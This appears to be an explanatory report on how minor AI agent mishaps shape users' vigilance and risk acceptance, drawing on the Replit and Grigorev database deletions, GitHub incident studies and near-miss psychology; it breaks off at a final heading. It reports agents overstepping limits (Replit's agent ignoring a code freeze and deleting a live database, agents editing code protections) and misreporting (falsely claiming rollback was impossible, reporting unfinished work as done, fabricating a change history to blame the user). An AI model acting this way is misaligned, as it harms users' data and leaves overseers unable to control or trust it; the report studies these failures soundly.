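# How minor AI agent mishaps affect users' vigilance and their acceptance of risk

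## What is a minor agent mishap, and what could a user learn from it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Its mistakes directly affect somebody's files, inbox or database, whereas a user still has to decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice. Many of these mistakes do little damage, or reversible damage, and the user continues using the same agent.

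A user who recovers a folder that an agent deleted might watch the agent more closely from then on, or might conclude that deleted folders can be recovered. Research on near misses in engineering, operators of automated machinery and computer security warnings bears on which of these happens. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began to study agent users themselves.

### Authority and overreach

A user gives an agent authority by granting it access, such as to a folder, a password or a server, and by setting when it must stop and ask. A permission prompt is a request that the user approve an action before it runs, while an auto-approve setting lets the agent act without asking each time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows either arrangement. Some programmers prefer to let it run on its own, partly because that saves time, according to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*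 (Nolan, 2026). An agent that asks about every step but works on a company's live database has much more authority than one on auto-approve in an empty test folder, because a single careless approval could damage the company's data.

Overreach is an agent action beyond what the user asked for or authorized, whether or not it does harm. If a user asks for a fix to one function and the agent also rewrites three others, it has overreached, even if all three now work better. A user may later regret telling an agent to delete a folder, but the agent did not overreach by deleting it. Instructions are often too vague to tell whether an agent overreached. "Tidy up this project" authorizes something, but the user may not know what until the agent has done it.

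Some overreach, like the three rewritten functions, does the user no harm and may go unnoticed. Other mishaps do damage that someone then repairs. In November 2026, an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In other cases, the damage lasts. Here, a minor mishap is an unwanted agent action that causes no harm, little harm, or harm that is later repaired. It becomes a forgiven mishap if the user keeps delegating similar work to the agent.

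### Potential harm and realized harm

The word "minor" is a little treacherous, because it describes only how things turned out. Suppose two people ask the same agent to clear temporary files off a laptop, and both times it also deletes a folder with four years of family photographs. Ana's laptop copies itself to an external drive every night, and she has the photographs back in ten minutes. Ben's drive came unplugged in the spring, and his photographs are gone. Realized harm, the damage an action in fact did, was ten minutes for Ana and the photographs for Ben. Potential harm, what the action could reasonably have led to when it ran, was the photographs in both cases, because the agent ran the same command without looking for a backup. (A study of incidents reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, which the next section takes up, codes the two separately.)

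Ana's backup drive protected her throughout, but the agent would have behaved the same way without it. She therefore has good reason to trust her backups but no new reason to trust the agent. It matters whether she distinguishes between the two. Her case is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some minor mishaps, such as a misnumbered page, are not near misses.

### The Replit deletion

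Replit is a California company whose agent builds software from instructions in ordinary English, a practice called vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies, set out to build an app with it and posted about his progress. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting the app without being asked and filling the database with invented people. Lemkin kept using it, and on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

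Lemkin then imposed a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted the live database anyway. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's staff had not realized that the app used one database for both testing and live data. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked.

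Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Researchers have examined this kind of response in studies of trust repair after software failures. The company also began separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

Some details are less certain than the many retellings suggest. According to The Stack, Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so the terms of the freeze rest on his description. He said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr links those warnings to the freeze, while The Register links them to fabricated data. It is also unclear how much harm the deletion did. The app was a demonstration, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* says Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives a similar figure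 for the time spent building before the deletion.

The most instructive part is that Lemkin kept using Replit afterwards. He wrote "I will never trust Replit again," in a post quoted by Analytics India Magazine, but was using it again on 19 July. The next day the agent broke another freeze, seconds after he had posted that no freeze could be enforced, and he still continued. On 22 July he wrote that agents "cannot be trusted" (SFist, 2025), but explained in the same run of posts that he was staying because he knew the app. He also thought competing products would not be much better, according to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025). He told Fortune that one thing he would do differently was challenge the agent's claim about the database instead of relying on it.

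By late 2025, Lemkin had more than ten live apps built on Replit and described its agent as "part of my team" in a post for SaaStr (2025). In 2026, his company had three people and more than twenty agents, including one built on Replit that sends marketing campaigns autonomously. But the article that reports this (SaaStr, 2026) also advises companies to review every output of a new agent for 30 days before it goes out. Lemkin is not a typical customer, since he had by then given a presentation at Replit and its executives had appeared at his conference.

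### Grigorev's database

Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, lost more and made more changes. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what already exists. The agent recommended keeping the new site separate from his course platform. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev says he overruled it to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

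Grigorev had also left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform found nothing on its list and started building everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but it had already created some of them because he was running it with permission checks switched off, as he explains in the Rootly interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and leave the live system alone, and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it over the current one without Grigorev noticing, then proposed a single "destroy" command as a simpler way to clean up. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run. The command now applied to everything in the old file, including the live platform and two and a half years of student work.

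This is not a clear case of overreach. Grigorev had told the agent to leave the live system alone, so the result went beyond what he authorized, but he saw the command and did not stop it. He calls the incident his own fault. A permission prompt might not have helped, since he had looked at the dangerous step and found it reasonable.

The automatic backups he was counting on had disappeared along with the database. Amazon's cloud service, which hosted the platform, had a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. Without that copy, the loss would have been permanent for his older courses.

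Some of Grigorev's safeguards limit the damage: backups stored independently of the database, a daily test that they can be restored, protection against deletion, and a state file in shared storage. Others limit what the agent can do. He writes in his post-mortem that agents no longer execute Terraform commands, and that he reviews each plan by hand and runs every destructive action himself. He doesn't want to give up a tool that saves him so much time. When Rootly asked where he draws the line on good practice, he named overconfidence in his own Terraform skills as a remaining problem, saying, "I think I still have that one."

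### A loss that nobody repaired

The deletion of a finished season of the Swedish reality series *The Challenge Sverige* shows what lasting damage looks like, but on present evidence it cannot be blamed on an AI agent. In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, from unnamed sources, that an agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of the second season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the story outside Sweden. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027, as Gil (2026) noted in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the deletion to human error with no AI involved, according to Priestley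 (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

An agent seems to have caused a smaller loss in July 2025, when Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at a security company, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files to a new folder. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* quotes the agent's explanation that the folder had never been created and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. The agent called the failure irreversible, but the Replit case is a reason to be cautious about accepting that claim from an agent.

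### Caution or acceptance

One hypothesis is that users become more cautious after a mishap because they have seen what the agent can do and want to guard against it. The other is that they tolerate more overreach because they have seen that it is survivable. This second process is called risk normalization if it leads to a lasting rise in the level of risk that a person or group treats as acceptable. The hypotheses make different predictions about four things, which do not necessarily change together.

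| Outcome | If mishaps teach caution | If mishaps teach acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the risk | Serious harm seems more likely than before | Serious harm seems less likely, or no longer worth worrying about |
| Checking | The user reads plans and commands more closely and catches more faults | The user skims or skips them and catches fewer |
| Authority granted | Narrower access, more permission prompts | Wider access, more auto-approve |
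| Continued use | Goes on within limits, or stops | Goes on, and often grows |

Here, vigilance means checking that can catch a fault. It is measured by what users do, because a user can feel very careful while approving everything.

A user could reasonably become either warier or more relaxed after a repaired mishap, as some rough arithmetic with invented figures shows. Let the expected loss from handing over a task be *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the agent deletes something it should not, *r* is the chance that the deletion is permanent, and *L* is the work lost if it is. A newcomer puts *p* at 1 in 1,000, *r* at one half and *L* at 100 hours, so the expected loss is 3 minutes per task. Then the agent deletes something and the newcomer recovers it. The newcomer raises *p* to 2 in 1,000 and lowers *r* to one third, so the expected loss rises to 4 minutes. An experienced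 user who starts with the same *r* and *L* but puts *p* at 10 in 1,000 has an expected loss of 30 minutes. After the same mishap, that user raises *p* to 11 in 1,000 and lowers *r* to one third, so the expected loss falls to 22 minutes.

The fall in *r* is justified only if whatever saved the data will be there next time. Lemkin learned that Replit's rollback worked. Grigorev also got everything back, but he learned that his backups had been deleted along with his database and that his data was recovered from a copy he had not known about. That is a reason to raise *r*.

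Continued use alone doesn't show which hypothesis is right, because Grigorev and Lemkin both kept using agents but responded differently. Grigorev stopped letting the agent run the commands. Lemkin later gave agents more to do, even though he kept saying they could not be trusted. People also keep using agents for reasons unrelated to risk, and Lemkin's were familiarity and the lack of a better alternative.

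A user's decision to give an agent more authority is easier to interpret than continued use, but the product may have changed in the meantime. Replit's *Data recovery* page now offers a way to restore both test and live databases, and lists an agent session that "went sideways" among the ordinary reasons for doing so. A user who hands more work to an agent that can no longer reach the live data may be running less risk than before. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so diagnosing it requires knowing both how reliable the system is and how closely the user checks it. The best test would track how much the same people check an agent and how much authority they give it, before and after a mishap, and compare them with users of the same agent who had none.

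## Do users notice the mishaps that happen to them?

A mishap can change a user's mind about an agent only if the user notices that something went wrong, traces it to the agent, and understands what the action could have led to. Lemkin and Grigorev easily met the first two conditions, since a missing database is hard to overlook and each was working with an agent at the time. Users may not notice smaller mishaps.

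### Seeing that something went wrong

An agent may take many steps between user messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an error in an early step can pass unnoticed into later ones, and that the user may get control back only when the action has finished. The agent's own summary is not reliable either. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 logged sessions for moments when a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. They found 16,118 such moments, and in 23% of them the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying a feature was finished when it still failed.

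Users sometimes notice a mishap only long after the task is done. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

Automated checks catch only some of these mishaps. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system whose 4,286 tests kept passing during most of its silent failures, partly because the study collected failures that the tests had missed. Still, the most productive way to find failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would, and the team began setting aside half an hour a week for this. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) also documents agent-written security fixes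 that pass tests but leave the vulnerability in place.

Chatbot users often let failures pass without comment. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no sign of a problem. Those users may still have noticed. The most common pattern was a user who left abruptly, perhaps because the answer was plainly bad. Most of the conversations also had only one user message, which left no room for a complaint, and in longer conversations the invisible share fell to 50%. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages, failures were much rarer and most were still invisible, but no user was there to react, so this doesn't show whether people today notice more.

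Users can inspect the files an agent has changed. But the 73 experienced users surveyed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) judged the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice.

### When users noticed in 30 episodes

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how users find out about agent mishaps. It covers 30 episodes involving Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, drawn from GitHub issues, which are public posts where users report software problems.

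Yan selected the episodes in two passes. The first search, of Claude Code and Codex issues, returned 137. Yan picked 16 that looked informative, without recording why, and kept 13. A wider search that added Gemini CLI returned 1,161 issues, including the original 16. A script ranked these by whether they seemed to mention a consequential action, an expectation about what the agent was allowed to do, and an attempt to step in or recover. It marked 608 as promising. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked issues not already coded and kept 15. One issue contained reports from three people, so the 28 issues yielded 30 episodes.

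To qualify, an issue had to show what the user wanted, what limit the user expected to hold, and an action or a change in the agent's controls that had real consequences. In every qualifying issue, either the agent had apparently crossed that limit or the user had tried and failed to stop the agent or recover.

| When the user noticed | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Before the agent acted | 0 |
| While the agent was acting | 9 |
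| Once the agent had finished, but before anything else followed from it | 5 |
| Only once there was damage | 16 |

The zero for permission prompts is weak evidence, because a user who spots a bad command in a prompt and refuses it has usually suffered no consequences. Such a case would rarely qualify for the table, and few people would bother to report it. The rest of the table is more informative. More than half of these users noticed the mishap only once there was damage, even though they were mostly experienced developers with access to logs and version history.

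Noticing a mishap in time did not always help. When a Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" during unrequested edits, the agent stopped editing but then ran a command to revert the files without checking for unsaved work. Across the 30 episodes, users fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight, and tried but failed to contain it in another eight.

### Tracing it to the agent

In one of Yan's Claude Code episodes, the visible damage was far removed from its cause. The user kept safety rules in files inside a project's subfolders, a documented feature, and expected them to apply whenever the agent worked there. But Claude Code loaded those rules only when the agent opened a file with a dedicated reading tool. The agent was running in a mode that instructed it to read and write files with shell commands (typed operating system commands) instead, so it edited files without the rules.

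An AI agent ran a command that wrote a null byte, an invisible character, into a text file. The corrupted file went into version control and from there into the backups. The user noticed only days later, when Git, the version-control program, began treating the file as binary data instead of text. Restoring the file from backup also restored the null byte.

Git's odd behaviour showed that a file was damaged, but not that the agent was responsible, let alone that its rules had never loaded. A controlled test in the same GitHub thread established that the rules had not loaded. A user who concludes that the agent ignored the rules may write firmer ones in the same place, and those will not load either.

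In 17 of the 30 episodes, as in this one, a control worked as its developers had built it, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. In another of the 17, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions for three days while the tool's diagnostic showed no problem. In three other episodes, the user understood a control correctly but it failed. For example, a Gemini CLI user wrote 14 rules against dangerous commands and checked that the program listed them as active, but the agent still twice deleted a branch, which is a separate line of work in the project. In five more episodes, the user had relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. In the last five, the user had not known that the agent or tool could do what it did.

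Agents often work under their user's own account, which removes another clue. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial technology startup where coding agents shared credentials with people. The records didn't show who had acted, so they looked the same as those of a team in which one person submits a change and another approves it. Agents made every change to the code's protections that appeared in the session transcripts.

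An agent's explanation can also mislead. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent rewrote code that the user had told it to leave alone. When the new code crashed, the agent produced a false history of changes to explain why, and later said it had tried to blame the user. People can also wrongly blame an agent, as apparently happened in reports about the deleted season of *The Challenge Sverige*.

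### Grasping what could have happened

A user who has found the damage and its cause may still judge the action by its outcome. Yan recorded potential harm and realized harm separately. To limit hindsight bias, Yan wrote a description of the action without its outcome, judged from it what the action could reasonably have led to, and only then coded the damage.

Thirteen of the 30 actions could have exposed credentials, affected an outside service or a live system, or done something irreversible. Documented damage was significant or critical in five actions and unknown in three more. The two scales use different categories, so the 13 and the five are only roughly comparable. For example, Yan rated the potential harm of deleting the branch as high because deletion destroys any work that exists only on that computer. The actual harm was lower because the branch could be restored from a remote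 copy, much as Ana had her backup drive.

However, Yan made these ratings, and nobody asked the people who filed the reports how bad they thought things could have been. The study therefore shows that several of them had a narrow escape, but not whether they realized it.

### What users changed afterwards

In the reports that described what users did next, they tended to rely less on the agent to follow a rule and more on mechanisms they could inspect. One user added a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, to check every file that a sub-agent tried to write. Another moved rules to a place where the agent would always load them. Others disabled a feature because they found its effects unpredictable, or would not press "Continue" without first seeing which steps the agent would repeat.

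Adding a hook looks like caution because it limits what the agent can do, but it may also let the user read less closely than before. That is a sensible trade if the hook works, though it would still show up as a drop in the user's own checking.

Yan warns that most reports end at the workaround, so they cannot show whether the new habits lasted or whether trust came back. The reports may also miss the users who would best fit the hypothesis that mishaps make users more accepting of risk, because someone who restored the file and carried on unbothered had little reason to write an issue.

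The study has other limits. Yan did all the coding alone, with an AI assistant suggesting codes, and never carried out a planned recheck of about a fifth of the episodes. New kinds of technical fault were still turning up in the last batch of issues. Yan also chose cases for what they could reveal, not to represent agent users in general, so the 30 episodes are good evidence of how people lose track of an agent but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

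### Why public reports cannot give a rate

Larger collections do not solve this problem, because a mishap becomes public only if someone notices it, connects it to an agent and thinks it worth writing up. In an invented example, agents delete a database in 10 of every million tasks and quietly corrupt a file in 1,000. If half the deletions but only one in a thousand corruptions become public, readers will see five reports of deletion for every report of corruption, although corruption is a hundred times as common.

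Severe mishaps made up a much larger share of one collection of public reports than of one set of session logs. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues and rated nearly 60% of the failures high or critical, including 27% that were critical, meaning they did immediate and irreversible harm. In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the only harm in 90.5% of the episodes was wasted effort and lost trust, while 0.07%, or 11 cases, did damage that was hard to reverse. Some of the difference arises because Al Hasan and Biswas left out ordinary bugs. But people also have much more reason to file a public report about a wiped project than about having to repeat an instruction to an agent.

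Near misses are especially scarce in public records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) assembled 487 public records of agent-related events. Of the 92 failures that no attacker had triggered, 87 had real consequences for someone. Harmless failures rarely become public, so this doesn't show that agent failures nearly always do harm. The registry's figures also depend heavily on which sources publish. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved realized harm, but leaving out the ten largest sources raises that to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate failure rates. They note that NASA's much older voluntary reporting system for aviation has the same limitation.

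METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a more selective catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which had 44 entries by June 2026. It includes cases where an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Cases from public documents must also be described in enough detail, which rules out mishaps that nobody noticed.

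The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which favour surprising or controversial events, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A steady rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, because a raw count mixes together several things. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If twice as many people start using agents, reports could double without the agents becoming any less safe.

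Asking users directly avoids some of these filters, but users may still forget failures. Mittal and colleagues counted how often Reddit posts described each of 23 kinds of agent failure, then showed 73 survey participants examples and asked whether they had experienced them. The Reddit and survey rankings were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement. The survey ranking is rough, because only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. When participants had to recall a failure without examples, only half described a specific one. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology said they had experienced it, but none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted.

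Session logs don't depend on users' memory, but Tang and colleagues could use them to count a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They therefore missed every error that someone fixed by hand without mentioning it. They would probably have missed the null byte too, because its user discovered it days after the agent had finished.

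## Does a harmless mishap look like a warning or like reassurance?

A harmless overreach shows a user that the agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, but also that doing so doesn't always cause harm. Probability theory offers a way to weigh these two pieces of evidence. Psychologists have tested how people respond to harmless mishaps, though mostly with spacecraft, hurricanes and surgery rather than AI agents.

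### What a careful reasoner would conclude

We can model the risk of a task as the chance that the agent overreaches multiplied by the chance that an overreach does harm. The user is unsure of both chances, and a Beta distribution can describe the uncertainty about each with two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The user updates it by adding one to *a* each time the event happens and one to *b* each time it could have happened but did not.

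Suppose the user starts with Beta(1, 99) for overreach, which averages 1 in 100, and Beta(1, 1) for harm, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely and averages one half. Suppose too that the two are independent, so that the frequency of overreach carries no information about how often it does harm. The estimated risk is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0050, or 5 harmful overreaches in 1,000 tasks. After *n* tasks with *k* overreaches, all harmless, the estimate becomes:

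(1 + *k*)/(100 + *n*) × 1/(2 + *k*)

| Tasks | Harmless overreaches | Chance of overreach | Chance that overreach does harm | Risk per task | Risk per task had there been no overreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.33 | 0.0061 | 0.0045 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.0062 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.055 | 0.08 | 0.0046 | 0.0025 |

The estimated risk per task rises and then falls. Harmless overreaches affect the estimate through the factor (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k*), which starts at one half, rises to two thirds after one overreach and then slowly approaches 1. They can therefore at most double the estimate, and most of their effect comes early. Every task without harm lowers the estimate, and this effect has no such limit. With one overreach in every ten tasks, the estimate peaks after 20 tasks and is back at 0.0050 after 80.

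As the last column of the table shows, a user who saw 100 tasks and no overreach would put the risk at 0.0025, little more than half the estimate of the user who saw ten harmless overreaches. Even the tenth overreach, if it comes on the hundredth task, raises the estimate very slightly. So for this user, each harmless mishap is a mild warning, and only the uneventful tasks in between justify relaxing.

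All of this assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones. If the user with ten harmless overreaches now gives the agent access to a live database, the old tasks provide almost no information about how often an overreach would do harm there, so that chance should go back to something like one half. The agent's tendency to overreach may well carry over, however. If it does, the estimate becomes 0.055 × 0.5 = 0.0275, about six times what it was before the user granted more authority. A user who widened the agent's access because ten mishaps had done no harm would be relying on the record where it is least informative.

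New kinds of harm cause a similar problem. A user can't judge the risk of a leaked password from ten deleted files that were restored from a backup, because a backup can't undo a leak. The calculation also counts a harmful overreach as one event whether the user loses a minute's work or a year's. And it uses the user's count of harmless cases, which will be too high if some damage hasn't been noticed yet, as with the null byte that sat in a file for days.

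### How people respond to near misses

People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led, depending on the version, to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission failed. The researchers argue that both the manager and the organization therefore miss a chance to learn.

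In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had people make the risky choices themselves. Participants entered daily operations and could look up estimates of wheel damage, and students received payoffs. In one experiment, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. The near-miss information led people to choose a riskier option.

Participants with near-miss information did so because they felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered the probability they assigned to failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were updating their estimates as in the calculation above, and concluded that the risk people felt had diverged from the risk they calculated. They speculate that people feel risk through associations and calculate it by applying rules.

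If agent users behave similarly, asking them how dangerous an agent is could fail to detect a mishap's effect. Someone might give the same estimate before and after the mishap but still hand over riskier work afterward. Lemkin, who gave agents more to do while calling them untrustworthy, may be an example.

The pattern extends beyond spaceflight. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier near misses can lower people's perception of a hazard, and that people who see little risk rarely take precautions. Expertise did not seem to help much, since risk experts as well as members of the public became less protective, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

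### "It held" and "it almost failed"

A near miss can reassure people or warn them, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes resilient near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur because the system held, from vulnerable ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. In the study, people who saw a near miss as resilient went on to underestimate the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as vulnerable counteracts this effect.

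People can usually interpret the same harmless mishap as either a warning or reassurance. Writing for PreventionWeb, Dillon gives the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents can take this as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant.

However, a vulnerable reading may only cancel the reassurance. In this line of research, people who heard about a vulnerable near miss were about as likely to take precautions as people who heard about no near miss, whereas a reassuring reading reduced caution.

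Much of the hurricane evidence also comes from written scenarios, and people who live through a close call may react differently. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* surveyed agricultural students in Ireland about the risk of injury on farms. About a quarter of them, 106 students, had experienced a close call in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of this group reported high risk perception, depending on the type of risk, and the link between close calls and risk perception was statistically significant. Among the 58 students who had suffered a severe injury, 98% reported high risk perception for every type.

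This survey result is the opposite of what one would expect from the experiments, but it is weaker evidence about cause. Students who have close calls may work on more dangerous farms and know it, so the danger could explain both the close calls and the worry. The survey also measured perceived risk, and Dillon and Tinsley's work is a reason not to assume that people who perceive more risk take more precautions. Still, near misses may not reassure everyone. Dillon's PreventionWeb article mentions a 1998 hurricane study that found no "cry wolf" effect, the tendency to stop heeding warnings after false alarms.

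Knowing that a loss was close can also make people feel lucky. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* reports two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 participants. Participants rated themselves as luckier when the wheel stopped close to a major penalty and less lucky when it stopped close to a jackpot. In the smaller experiment, the people who responded most strongly were those who, in a separate test of regret and relief, compared outcomes more with what might have been. A user who thinks about how nearly an agent caused harm may therefore feel fortunate rather than exposed, and see little reason to check its next command.

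### One deletion described in both ways

Ana, whose backup drive saved her family photographs, could accurately describe her mishap in two ways. She could say that the agent deleted a folder by mistake and the backup worked, or that the agent deleted four years of photographs, which she would have lost if her drive had come unplugged.

If Ana responds as people did in the near-miss experiments, the description of a working backup should make her more willing to give the agent more to do, while the description of photographs nearly lost should leave her about as careful as before. This prediction is inferred from research on hazards other than AI agents. Ana can change the agent's access within minutes, so a warning might be easier for her to act on than for a coastal resident.

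The inference matters because the agent often supplies the first description of the mishap. If the agent apologises and reports that it has restored the missing folder, its message favours the resilient reading unless it also explains that the folder survived only because of a backup it had not looked for. Agents can also be too pessimistic. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered.

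### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Near misses look like successes partly because people judge a decision by its result, even when the result doesn't show how good the decision was. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died.

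The students knew the same odds as the physician, so the patient's outcome gave them no further evidence about whether operating had been sensible. Yet across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Students showed no bias in 46% of the pairs, giving both versions the same rating, but many of them said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

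Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should affect the rating. Seven said it should not, but those seven still showed the bias.

A later experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision maker had private information. Forty people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate choices such as one between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. They rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. They also considered what would have happened otherwise, rating the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if he would have won.

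Across all the gambles, outcomes that happened moved the ratings by about 10 points, and outcomes that would have happened moved them by about 5. People therefore consider an event that never occurred if someone tells them about it, but they give it less weight. Agent users rarely get that information. After a harmless deletion, they see nothing on the screen about the time they would have lost without the backup.

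The basic result held up when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one version, so no one could repeat an earlier answer. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Most participants thought that outcomes should count, but the 44 who said they should not also showed the bias, with a gap of 0.64.

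*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes a stricter version of the test. In it, the operation that succeeded had an 8% death rate and the one that killed the patient had a 2% death rate, so the decision to operate was sounder in the fatal case. Participants still rated the decision higher in the successful case, at 1.66 against 0.88. A later wave of the survey gave similar results.

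The most relevant result for users of agents is Baron and Hershey's finding that people were more willing to let a decision maker decide for them after a good outcome. In one experiment, the effect on competence ratings ranged from slightly negative to nearly 12 points out of 100 across the pairs of cases. Aiyer and colleagues cite work in which investment outcomes affected trust in financial agents even though chance had determined those outcomes. If the same holds for software, a user whose files survived a reckless command would give the agent more freedom to act than a user whose files did not, even though both agents had behaved identically.

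It is less clear that a harmless outcome makes people more trusting than they would have been if they had learned nothing about the outcome. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original included a group that wasn't told the outcome. The difference in judgments after success and failure might arise mainly because people judge failure harshly, with little extra credit for success. In that case, a harmless mishap would fail to alarm users but wouldn't encourage them either. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on choice partly address this question, because their comparison group received no near-miss information.

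### When relaxing is reasonable

Near-miss researchers tend to treat relaxing after a near miss as a mistake, and Tinsley and colleagues call the resulting underestimate of danger illegitimate. That criticism is fair if the person already knows the odds. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone drawing cards from a deck can learn from each draw if they don't know how many cards are red, but not if they know the deck is ordinary and put each card back. The choice people made in the near-miss experiment is hard to defend, because they had failure data in front of them and took the riskier option without necessarily thinking failure less likely.

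Few users know how often their agent overreaches or how often overreaching does harm, and a new version may change both rates. A harmless mishap is therefore evidence about both, and whether it should reassure users depends on what they already knew.

Two variants of the earlier calculation show that the effect of a harmless overreach depends on what the user is unsure about. Suppose a long-time user is certain that the agent overreaches in 1 task in 100, but has no idea how often that does harm. One harmless overreach lowers the estimated risk of harm per task from 0.0050 to 0.0033, so this user has good reason to relax a little. Another user is certain that half of all overreaches do harm, but is unsure how often they happen. One harmless overreach in ten tasks raises that user's estimate from 0.0050 to 0.0091, which is good reason to be more careful.

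What prevented the harm also matters. Dillon and Tinsley define near misses as events in which chance played a role in averting failure. If an agent oversteps and a nightly backup that the user has tested repairs the damage, a working safeguard rather than chance averted the failure. The user can then reasonably worry less about losing files, but not less about the agent.

A sound reason to relax can justify less checking of the same kind of work, with the same access and safeguards, but not moving the agent to work the safeguard doesn't cover, as the jump to 0.0275 showed. Ana's drive protects her photographs, but it wouldn't help if the agent sent them to the wrong person.

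### What the first studies of AI add

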